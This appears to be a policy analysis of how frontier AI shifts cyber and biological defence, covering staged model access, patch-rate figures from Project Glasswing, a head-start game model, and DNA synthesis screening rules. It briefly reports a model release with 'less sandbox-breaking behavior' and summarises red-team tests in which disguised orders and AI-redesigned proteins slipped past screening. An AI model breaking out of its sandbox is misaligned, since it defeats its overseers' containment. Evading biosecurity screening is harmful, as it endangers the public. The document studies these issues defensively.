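A patch protects only those who install it. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue that debates about the balance between attackers and defenders have little relevance to most companies, because participants assume that defenders notice threats and respond to them. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication.

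Neglect of this kind has already been expensive. The WannaCry attack of 2017 affected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited. In the same year, the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw and patched most of its systems within days, but missed one old application. Two months later, attackers got in through that application and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice. Auditors had told the company years earlier to automate its patching and keep a full inventory of its systems.

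Most careless organisations have escaped such attacks, which Murphy and Stone attribute largely to a shortage of skilled attackers. As an invented example, suppose that attacking a small clinic takes $20,000 of a hacker's time and brings in $5,000 on average, so it isn't worth doing. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, the clinic becomes a target even though its defences are no worse than before. AI also shortens the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks on it, so a clinic that catches up with today's best practice may still fix flaws too slowly.

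Releasing a model that finds software flaws could help a large technology company, which can run it on all its code, while harming a clinic with no security staff. Giving defenders early access doesn't directly solve this problem, because the clinic can do little with the model.

Differential access tries to account for these differences by basing access on how dangerous a capability is and how well a defender can use it. A developer might promote a low-risk tool to everyone, give a more dangerous one to vetted security researchers, and reserve the most dangerous for a handful of organisations. The clinic would usually benefit more from its software supplier having the model than from having it directly. But the clinic gains nothing until someone installs the supplier's patch, so a developer that wants to protect clinics also has to consider automatic updates and outside technical help.

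### The case against holding models back

Rescorla thinks it is too late to stop capable attackers by restricting models. Open-weight models that can find and exploit flaws are already widely available, and criminals will get them even if some countries ban them. Rescorla accepts that cyber attackers have the advantage now and may keep it for some time, but thinks governments would do better to fund and coordinate repairs, starting with critical systems such as hospitals and with open-source programs that many people use and few are paid to maintain. AI could also rewrite old programs in safer languages, though engineers would struggle to review so much new code.

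In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object to restrictions that act on predicted harm, burden companies instead of the criminals who misuse their tools, and bypass ordinary lawmaking. Controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The best models are "at most a few months" ahead of widely available ones, so a government would need ever more intrusive controls to keep a capability scarce. If restriction were the main defence, one cheaper training method could defeat it.

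Kapoor and Narayanan also appeal to history. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have been better than people at finding some software flaws. Defenders used these tools too, and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. When computer worms spread across the early internet, the remedies were better patching, safer browsers and rewards for people who reported flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this was painful, and that at one point teenagers could knock major shopping sites offline.

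The history of earlier tools is less reassuring if Murphy and Stone are right about the shortage of skilled attackers. Those tools found flaws, but people still had to choose the targets and carry out most of the attack. AI can do more of that work, so past experience may not show how well small organisations will cope.

Other critics have more practical doubts about the alternatives to resilience. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* predicts that the main task will become hardening and monitoring the systems people use, as in fraud prevention. A Lawfare article warns that government review with unknown standards is unlikely to make releases reliably safer, and that reviewing releases misses the risks of models that companies use internally.

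These arguments are strongest against a permanent ban. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and that checks before release could give defenders more time to prepare if governments do them well. Toner also opposes long-term restriction, but wants to lengthen the adaptation buffer, the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. Developers can help by delaying open releases, and researchers by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Toner distinguishes this from trying to control whichever models are most advanced. A government can keep track of the few companies that can afford to train the best model, because the cost of doing so keeps rising, but any fixed capability soon becomes cheap to develop.

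A buffer is useful only if people prepare during it. For biological threats, Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment and building factories that can quickly expand vaccine production, neither of which needs AI. Bernardi and colleagues divide such preparations into avoidance, defence and remedy. A company facing AI-written phishing emails, for example, can make its staff's contact details harder to find, train staff to spot the emails, and plant misleading documents so that stolen files are less useful. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to identify risks, choose responses and carry them out.

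Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is poor at this kind of work, which requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Toner also accepts that the necessary changes may be too difficult. If hospitals do nothing with six extra months, the delay only postpones the attacks.

### A game of early access

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt and colleagues try to calculate how long a head start defenders should get. In their game, the AI lab moves first. It can release a new AI model to everyone, keep it from everyone, or give it to defenders now and to attackers some weeks later. Attackers use the previous model while they wait.

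The defender and the attacker then compete over one, two or three software flaws for 48 weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Each side tries one step a week, with a chance of success that depends on its AI model, and can try again if it fails. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also find the flaw by studying the patch.

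An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week, and the damage depends on how many machines still lack the patch. Landolt and colleagues estimate that adoption rises by about 11 percentage points a week, so a patch reaches everyone about nine weeks after it ships. They base this on an industry report that the software sector took about 63 days on average to fix known flaws.

They solve the game by working backwards from the last week to find each side's best strategy, then pick the head start that gives the lab the highest payoff. That payoff is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week of delay.

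The estimated chances of success allow a rough check of who wins the race. A step with a 31% chance of success each week takes 1/0.31, or about 3.2 weeks, on average. With Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026, the weekly chances are 31% for finding a flaw and 26% for writing an exploit. An exploit therefore takes about 7.1 weeks (1/0.31 + 1/0.26). The chances are 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it, so a patch takes about 10.2 weeks, including one to ship it. The same sum for all five AI models in the study gives these averages when both sides have the same one:

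| Model both sides use | Weeks to a working exploit | Weeks to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

With the two oldest models, the patch comes before the exploit on average. With Mythos Preview, the exploit comes three weeks before the patch. Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's longer series of steps and the fixed speed of patch adoption, but these can't fully explain it because both were the same with GPT-4o. Exploit writing also improved proportionally more than patch writing. Its chance of success each week rose from 4% to 26%, while the chance for patch writing rose from 9% to 31%.

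An attacker who has only Opus 4.6 needs about 11.7 weeks to write an exploit. Without early access to Mythos Preview, the defender's patch arrives three weeks after the exploit. Early access brings the patch forward to 10.2 weeks, a week and a half before the exploit, but only about a sixth of machines have the patch by the time the exploit is ready.

The full game gives similar results. When the attacker and defender switch from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview at the same time, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare hardly changes. With two flaws, the best head start for the defender with Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which brings attack frequency back to 0.27.

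### How far to trust the 168 days

Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate the weekly chances of success from test results in five different roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer. When they varied the estimates to reflect the differences between them, a head start was still the best policy in 80% to 95% of trials, depending on which new model the lab was releasing. But the estimates may share the same mistakes because they all come from GPT-5.1, so the true uncertainty could be larger.

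The case for a head start is more secure than the estimate of how long it should be. The best length depends on what each week of delay costs the lab. The researchers had no public data on this, so they chose a value within the range where a limited head start beats the alternatives. A higher cost would shorten the head start. The best length also depends on the number of flaws, and is typically 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 with two. The game can't handle more than three flaws because the calculation grows too quickly, while Mythos Preview found thousands. The defender in the game can also see exactly how far the attacker has got, which real defenders can't.

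Another assumption is that nothing leaks and the attacker has to use the previous model until the lab decides otherwise, whatever other developers do. Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models, which include the leading open-weight ones, have historically lagged by around six months to a year, although some recent ones are competitive on certain tasks. A 168-day head start would just fit within six months. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the gap is a few months at most, attackers would have an equivalent model before the head start ended.

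The game also assumes that the lab counts harm to defenders as its own loss. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a real lab might choose a shorter head start than is best for society. Liability could make a real lab care more about that harm, but only if victims can trace the damage to its model and the lab can afford to pay for it.

### What a rule should track

*The Oracle's Gambit* concludes that defenders' welfare depends on the gap in AI capability between attackers and defenders, not on the quality of the AI model that both sides use. This finding doesn't show whether the state of society's defences matters, because patch adoption, which is the societal defence, takes nine weeks in every release the paper compares.

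Spreading patches faster matters a good deal. If we assume for simplicity that each side finishes exactly at its average time, exposure can be measured as the number of weeks the attacker has a working exploit, with each week weighted by the share of machines still unpatched.

| | Patch reaches everyone in nine weeks | Patch reaches everyone in three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have Mythos Preview | 7.6 weeks | 4.6 weeks |
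| Attacker has only Opus 4.6 | 3.1 weeks | 0.4 weeks |

Either change helps, but only the two together nearly eliminate the exposure. For software, a rule should therefore track the time from the first working attack until the organisations at risk are protected, which depends on both the gap in AI capability and the speed of patching. The rule should also count slow organisations separately, because a hospital may take six months even when the average is nine weeks. A hospital that never patches needs backups or a supplier that installs updates for it, because no head start will protect it.

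A rule that depended only on how good defences are could also restrict a model for too long. If a country's hospitals never learned to patch their software quickly, the rule would still restrict the model long after attackers had an equivalent. By then, releasing it would add little risk, and the restriction would mostly keep a useful tool from defenders. A limit on release should therefore expire once attackers have an equivalent model, even if defences are still poor.

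The gap in AI capability is a worse guide for biology, because defenders with a better model may still be unable to produce a vaccine or a cure. A year's lead helps little if nobody uses it to improve DNA order screening or expand vaccine manufacturing, so a rule would have to measure those protections directly. The same goes for cloned voices, where safety depends on whether the person answering the phone has another way to check who is calling.

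## Measure the state of cyber defences

A rule for software should ideally track how long organisations stay exposed once an attack works. Nobody publishes that figure, so a drafter has to work it out by comparing the date of the first attack with the dates on which each flaw was found and its fix was written, released and installed. An index also needs to show how many of the systems a country most depends on, such as hospitals and payment networks, are covered by its other figures.

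### Where the figures come from

Most of the dates come from a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each entry gives a flaw a number and records the affected product and the date of publication.

Time to find would run from the day a programmer introduced a flaw to the day a defender discovered it. Outsiders can't see when a flaw was introduced in a closed-source product, so *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses the number of affected product versions as a rough substitute. Counting discoveries is easier, but the count rises both when defenders search harder and when programmers write worse code.

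Time to fix is easier to observe. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software companies, records when it reported each flaw and publishes an advisory once the company ships a fix. But an average of these times leaves out every flaw nobody has fixed yet. If a maintainer receives ten reports, fixes three in two weeks each and hasn't started on the other seven after two months, the average time to fix is still two weeks.

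In open-source software, shipping a fix can be a separate step from writing it, because groups such as Debian and Red Hat package other people's code and pass the fixes on to users. Their records are public, and Mosk found that the typical fix reached their users within a day.

Fixes protect users only once they are installed, and the public data on installation are worse than for any other step. Mosk could see when vendors released fixes but not when users installed them. An outside scan can detect which software version a public website runs, but not which version a records server inside a hospital's network runs. Surveys can cover such servers, but the British government's survey of businesses measured whether they had a policy on updating, not whether they had installed updates.

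Mosk studied time to exploitation by combining two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have used, one kept by the American government's cybersecurity agency and the other by the security company VulnCheck. The dates in them show when an attack became public knowledge, which may be long after it began. The first evidence of an attack typically came 175 days after a flaw was published for Chinese products, many of them home routers and cameras, and on the day of publication for products of the large American firms in the study. Yet attackers eventually used 1.6% of the Chinese flaws and 2.4% of the American ones, a much smaller difference. Mosk concludes that people notice attacks on Chinese products later, not that such attacks are much rarer. An index built on these dates would therefore make badly monitored systems look safer than they are.

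Averages can also mislead. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026), the security firm Mandiant put the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning attacks begin on average a week before the patch. Patching can still be worthwhile, because the average can only include flaws that attackers used, and a few extreme cases can dominate it. If attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it, the mean is minus seven days, although prompt patching would have stopped nine of the ten attacks. The same article reports that attackers now exploit 28.3% of CVEs within a day of disclosure. That can hardly be a share of all published flaws, since Mosk finds evidence of exploitation within two months for only about 1% of them.

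### Project Glasswing in May 2026

Project Glasswing is the best-documented attempt to strengthen defences before a release. Anthropic launched this staged-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The twelve launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and Anthropic itself, used the model to search their own code and open-source programs for flaws. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported flaws to their maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

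Coverage is hard to judge even in this well-documented case. The launch partners included one bank, JPMorganChase, but no hospital or power company. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations at launch and about 150 more in June, but did not name them. In October it began working with 11 firms on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Fixing one widely used program can protect thousands of organisations, so the number of participants may understate the benefit. But that number doesn't show how many hospitals run software that a participant has checked.

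Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws were found in the project's first weeks. Most of the detailed figures cover open-source projects, where Anthropic's model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but rated only 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%).

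Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before details become public. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Anthropic also stated that serious flaws found by the model took two weeks to patch on average. That average probably covers only the 75 patched flaws. If so, it has the same defect as the example of the ten reports, because it leaves out the other 455 flaws, which had not yet been patched and some of which may never be.

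Even then, the patch rate depended on which flaws were counted. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, quotes Anthropic's figures for flaws of every severity on the same day. Maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6%. Subtracting the serious flaws leaves about 22 patches for 1,066 lesser ones, or 2%. Maintainers seem to have dealt with the serious flaws first, as they should, but this lowers a patch rate that counts every flaw equally.

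### 217 fixes or 629

By November the disagreement over the figures was public. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings, of which 217 (0.6%) were marked fixed. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) listed the same number of findings but 629 patched flaws.

The 37,966 are candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw that its Claude models produced, before anyone checked it. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had told maintainers about 5,087, including 3,225 that it sent them directly and that might include false alarms. Maintainers had not been told about the other 32,879, so they could not have been slow to fix them.

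The two counts of fixes come from different records. The dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. The 217 come from Anthropic's ledger, which lists each finding's status and reveals details only after the disclosure period ends. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two, treats the 217 as the part of the 629 that the ledger marks as fixed.

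| Fixes counted | Out of | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked fixed in the ledger | 37,966 candidates | 0.6% |
| 217 marked fixed in the ledger | 5,083 reported flaws in the ledger | 4.3% |
| 629 patched according to the dashboard | 5,087 reported flaws | 12.4% |

The 5,083 comes from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), whose breakdown of the ledger leaves out duplicates, withdrawn entries and flaws not yet reported. The last of the three rows is the best for judging maintainers. The unreported candidates also matter for estimating how much danger remains, because an attacker with a similar model might find the real flaws among them.

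The trend also depends on which record is used. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck found 202 fixes in the ledger in September, and it had gained only 15 more by November. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, also noted that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in September. By that count, maintainers had patched 208 more by November. The ledger uses "duplicate" for findings that turned out to match another of Anthropic's own, so the growing number of duplicates, about 1,650, doesn't support VulnCheck's view that they are a sign of other people finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic withholds them. In September, though, Garrity did find 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

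VulnCheck's criticism is stronger on the quality of the reports. Anthropic says 94.2% of findings turn out to be real, but that figure covers only the sixth or so that outside firms reviewed, and it includes flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had judged that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, with nine still awaiting a verdict. Claude's severity ratings are also doubtful. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

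A low patch rate may therefore reflect poor reports as much as slow maintainers. KIberblick runs a small scanning service that checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. This is weak evidence, because the sample is small and KIberblick is describing its own work. Anthropic, meanwhile, has moved towards sending more unchecked reports. In October, it offered free scans to projects that ask for them, because its staff and partners had reviewed only about 6,000 of some 29,000 candidate flaws (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Maintainers who join have to do more of the checking themselves.

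Everyone who publishes these counts has something to sell. VulnCheck sells data on security flaws, KIberblick sells a scanning service, and Anthropic sells the model. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and they mostly agree once the reader knows what each one measures. But if a statute referred only to "the share of flaws fixed", people could argue for any figure from 0.6% to 12.4% on the same day.

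### What happened at the large firms

The ledger covers only a small part of what Glasswing found. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic said in October that partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, compared with 5,500 from Anthropic's open-source scanning by October. Partners often fix their own software without announcing it, so there is no public patch rate for the 129,000 flaws.

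Mosk's study is the best available substitute. Mosk compared 13 firms with access to Mythos Preview (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms that published at least one flaw between January 2024 and October 2026. None of the Chinese firms could join, because Anthropic's terms had barred Chinese-controlled firms from all its models since September 2025. Mosk measured how disclosures changed at the firms with access from October 2025 to September 2026, then subtracted the change at the Chinese firms over the same months to remove the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. Mosk attributes the remaining difference to access, which is correct only if disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups.

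On this comparison, disclosures at the firms with access rose by about 120%. Before the launch, the average firm published 29 flaws a month, so the rise is about 36 more a month. The margin of error is wide, at roughly 45% to 230%. Flaws that could do above-average damage rose somewhat more, to about two and a half times their earlier number.

The 120% estimate may be too high, because the Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison group. Most are far smaller, and Chinese law requires them to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they share abroad. Mosk found no sign that these rules changed in 2026, and no effect when the analysis was rerun as if the launch had happened a year earlier, which makes a coincidence less likely. A comparison with 26 large firms outside China gives a rise of only about 40%. That comparison has to stop in May because some of those firms may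 have gained access afterwards, and the effect seems to have grown later, so 40% may be too low.

It is also unclear how much of the rise came from Mythos Preview. Flaws credited to the firms' own teams rose from about 4 to 32 a month per firm, which fits the idea that the model helped them. But those flaws account for only about a third of the increase. Reports from outside researchers, who had no access to the model, roughly tripled. Better public AI tools or greater interest in security after the launch might explain some of that growth.

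The extra work apparently did not slow repairs. For flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, Mosk can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But repairs were already slow before the launch, when these vendors fixed only 28% of such flaws within 90 days. The data also include only flaws that were eventually fixed and disclosed. The 13 firms together published about 470 extra flaws a month, while Glasswing had found more than ten thousand serious ones by late May. At that pace, publishing ten thousand would take about 21 months. Firms may have quietly repaired many of the rest, or they may have a backlog that outsiders cannot see.

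Mosk's results on attacks are the easiest to misread, because the share of flaws that attackers exploited fell but the number did not. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of publication, and that share then fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. But both before and after the launch, the firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Over the longer period that Mosk used for this count, the firms had published about 340 flaws a month, so attackers exploited 1.9% of them within three months. Publishing two thirds more flaws with no change in attacks would by itself lower that share to about 1.1%.

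Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive. The data can rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate rise or fall. The Next Web reports a similar pattern in VulnCheck's industry-wide data for the first half of 2026. The share of published flaws that attackers use had fallen to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023, but the number exploited within 31 days was about 200, much as in 2024 and 2025. An index should therefore use the number of exploited flaws rather than the share, because the share would fall whenever companies published more flaws that attackers didn't want to use.

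VulnCheck instead takes low exploitation as evidence that the flaws were never very dangerous. Attackers have used only 2 of the 442 CVEs that it attributes to Anthropic. VulnCheck may be right, but the count would also be low if defenders had found and patched dangerous flaws before attackers noticed them.

### Why one national score hides the weakest

Mosk's results and the ledger can both be right, because they mostly describe different defenders. Microsoft and Google have paid security teams, control their own code and can release a fix when they choose. A volunteer who maintains a small program has to check strangers' reports and write fixes, often after work. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws it had reported to them.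 Anthropic attributed much of the difference to businesses fixing their own code.

Large firms depend on the volunteers too. One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers fixed it. If they had been too busy, the security teams at the companies that made those devices would have had to deal with it.

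An average across such different defenders can look good while some of them remain exposed. In an invented example, a country has 1,000 important systems, of which 900 install patches in a week and 100, all in small clinics, take four months. The average is about 18 days. A rule that loosens once the average falls below three weeks would loosen here, even though the clinics stay open to attack for more than three months after the other systems are patched. If the 900 then cut their time to three days, the average would fall below 15 days, but the clinics would be no safer.

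A better index would report, for each critical sector, how long it takes to patch 95% of systems. In the example, that figure is 120 days for the country as a whole, however quickly the 900 act. These data would be harder to collect, since small clinics are also the least likely to keep records of what they have installed. Inspectors could instead check a random sample of clinics, which costs money but doesn't depend on who volunteers data. Open-source projects need their own figures, based only on confirmed reports, so that false alarms don't count against maintainers.

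### Two days in July

A flaw in WordPress, the software behind about a third of websites, shows how quickly such figures can become irrelevant. In July 2026 a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way to take control of a site without a password. The company's *wp2shell* (2026) reports that the search took about ten hours and cost $25, and that nobody had found a flaw of this kind in WordPress's core code for almost a decade.

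| Date | Defenders | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Searchlight warns its own customers and tells them how to protect themselves | |
| 17 July | WordPress releases a patch and many sites update automatically; Searchlight publishes a warning but holds back the technical details | Within hours, people study the patch and publish working demonstrations of the attack |
| 19 July | Millions of sites had still been unpatched after the automatic updates | Reports of mass attacks appear |

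By most of the measures above, the defence went well. A defender found the flaw first, the patch was ready before the public knew, and automatic updates protected a large share of sites. Yet attackers needed less than two days, and the patch showed them where to look. An index based on whether sites updated within 90 days would count a site that installed the patch after 30 days as a success, although mass attacks had started four weeks before the site updated. For flaws like this one, an index has to measure update times in hours, and the share of sites with automatic updates enabled may be more informative than any average.

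The timeline comes from a company that sells early warnings and uses the case to advertise them. Still, its customers did have a two-day head start over other site owners.

Attackers sometimes find a flaw before defenders do. Earlier in the summer, Searchlight used AI to find several serious flaws in cPanel, a program for managing websites, and then learned that attackers had been exploiting one of them for two months. Faster patching would not have helped during those months, because there was no patch to install. To cover such flaws, an index needs to measure detection and resilience.

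### What Anthropic waited for

Anthropic made the release of Mythos-level models depend on its own safeguards, not on societal defences such as how many flaws maintainers had patched. In its May update, the company said it was holding the models back for lack of strong enough safeguards, and promised a general release once it had developed better ones. It urged software companies and their customers to patch faster, but set no level of patching they had to reach.

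Anthropic released the model on 9 June, nine weeks after the launch of Glasswing and 18 days after reporting 75 patches for 530 serious flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from treating this level of capability as too disruptive for any existing safeguards to selling it to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of the model. Fable 5, the public version, passes requests on certain dangerous topics to a weaker model. Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards removed and is available only to a small group of defenders. Anthropic's stated reason for the release was that the safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release".

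Anthropic continued to offer one version to everyone and the other only to approved users. It did so in September with the models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), and in November with version 5.2, which Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. In October, Anthropic divided approved security users into three tiers. In a test of 50 hacking tasks with another of its models, Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards stopped all 50 for an ordinary user and 46 for the lowest tier. The middle tier could attempt all 50 and completed 34.

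This is a defensible way to decide. If the safeguards work, attackers gain little from Fable, and the defenders' head start continues after the public release. The number of unpatched flaws then matters less than it would for open weights. But it matters a great deal once someone gets around the safeguards or a rival offers a similar model without them. Anthropic expected many companies to have such models soon.

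A regulator who wanted to apply a patch-rate threshold to the June release would have had little data. The latest published patch rates were 14% for serious flaws in open-source software and 6% for flaws of every severity. There was no figure for the partners' own software, which turned out to contain most of the verified flaws.

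## Measure biological screening and content detection

Laboratories that need a particular gene usually send its sequence, a string of letters that describes the molecule, to a company that makes the DNA and ships it to them. Someone who followed an AI model's advice on building a virus would probably need the same service. A regulator measuring biological defences would therefore start with how these companies check their orders.

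### How DNA companies check orders

A company that screens orders checks both the sequence and the buyer. Software compares the sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If part of it resembles a sequence of concern, a biologist examines the match, because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives. Staff also check who the customer is and whether they have a plausible use for the material. A university virologist with biosafety approval may receive something the company would refuse to send to a stranger's home address. If doubts remain, the company can ask for documents, turn the order down or report it.

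Many large companies screen orders voluntarily through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has estimated that its members make up about 80% of the market. Other companies skip the checks and save the cost. Benchtop synthesisers make DNA inside the customer's laboratory, so no supplier sees what the customer prints.

A dangerous order can get through because the company doesn't screen, because its software misses the match, or because its staff accept a bad explanation. The software's detection rate therefore measures only part of the defence.

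### What governments require

The American government has mostly acted by attaching conditions to its funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, describes one such condition, which required researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed the framework. Software had to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In May 2025 an executive order required agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

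*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the security nonprofit NTI, explains that recipients of federal life-science funding must now buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that verified software hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

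Testing is the most useful part of the new screening policy for measuring defences. Under the old framework, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that NIST will now test both software and suppliers with mock dangerous orders, known as red-teaming, and that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. But the policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and NIST's duties depend on funding it may not get.

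The policy also leaves out private buyers, so a company that sells only to them has no obligation to screen. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports further doubts from American scientists. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries that someone could divide an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, though many older ones are in use, and that people can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it. Esvelt still welcomes the policy because it will make misuse harder.

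The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan bill from January, would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines in the United States to screen its orders and customers. It provides for audits, red-teaming at random intervals and a shared system for detecting split orders. Companies that broke the rules could face penalties of up to $750,000. A related House bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). Neither bill had become law by mid-November, when NTI urged sponsors to merge the two and pass the result early in the next Congress.

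A third bill has advanced further in Congress but would do less. It moved from the House to the Senate on 21 July 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025). The bill supports voluntary standards, and the summary in the House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes it as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation".

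Britain relies on voluntary guidance, the government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, which addresses every user and provider operating in the country. In August 2026 ministers were considering a legal requirement, according to unnamed sources cited in The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

The European Union has proposed binding rules that include screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The proposal's text, published by the Council of the EU, attributes weak prevention and unfair competition to differing or missing national rules. In June 2026 ministers agreed on an accompanying directive, according to Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026), but the screening duties are in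 the main regulation, which was still under negotiation. Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026) describes a dispute over pharmaceuticals that could delay the DNA rules too.

American policy may affect screening abroad before these laws do. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

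The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have also called for mandatory screening, in a letter described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders of American DNA companies signed the letter too. AI developers evidently have some reason to support this defence even without a rule that rewards them for it.

### Two tests of screening

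In 2024 Esvelt's group reported an FBI-approved exercise in which it tried to buy fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which caused a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people. The researchers disguised their orders, and 36 of 38 companies shipped fragments. No single fragment could infect anyone, and American law didn't require companies to screen orders. The exercise also didn't establish whether a novice could have turned the fragments into a virus. But it tested the whole ordering process, including staff decisions, and that process failed at 95% of the companies.

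*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025), a study led by Microsoft, tested the software alone. The researchers used AI to redesign 72 dangerous proteins, producing more than 70,000 variants that differed in sequence from the originals but might still work. They ran the variants through four screening programs, one of which missed more than three quarters of them.

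The researchers warned the software's developers before publishing, and the group spent about ten months developing and distributing a fix. Afterwards the programs caught an average of 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work, but only about 72% of all variants. The 97% figure is more relevant to danger if the predictions of which variants would work are right. The researchers worked entirely on computers, so they couldn't establish how many variants would have been toxic.

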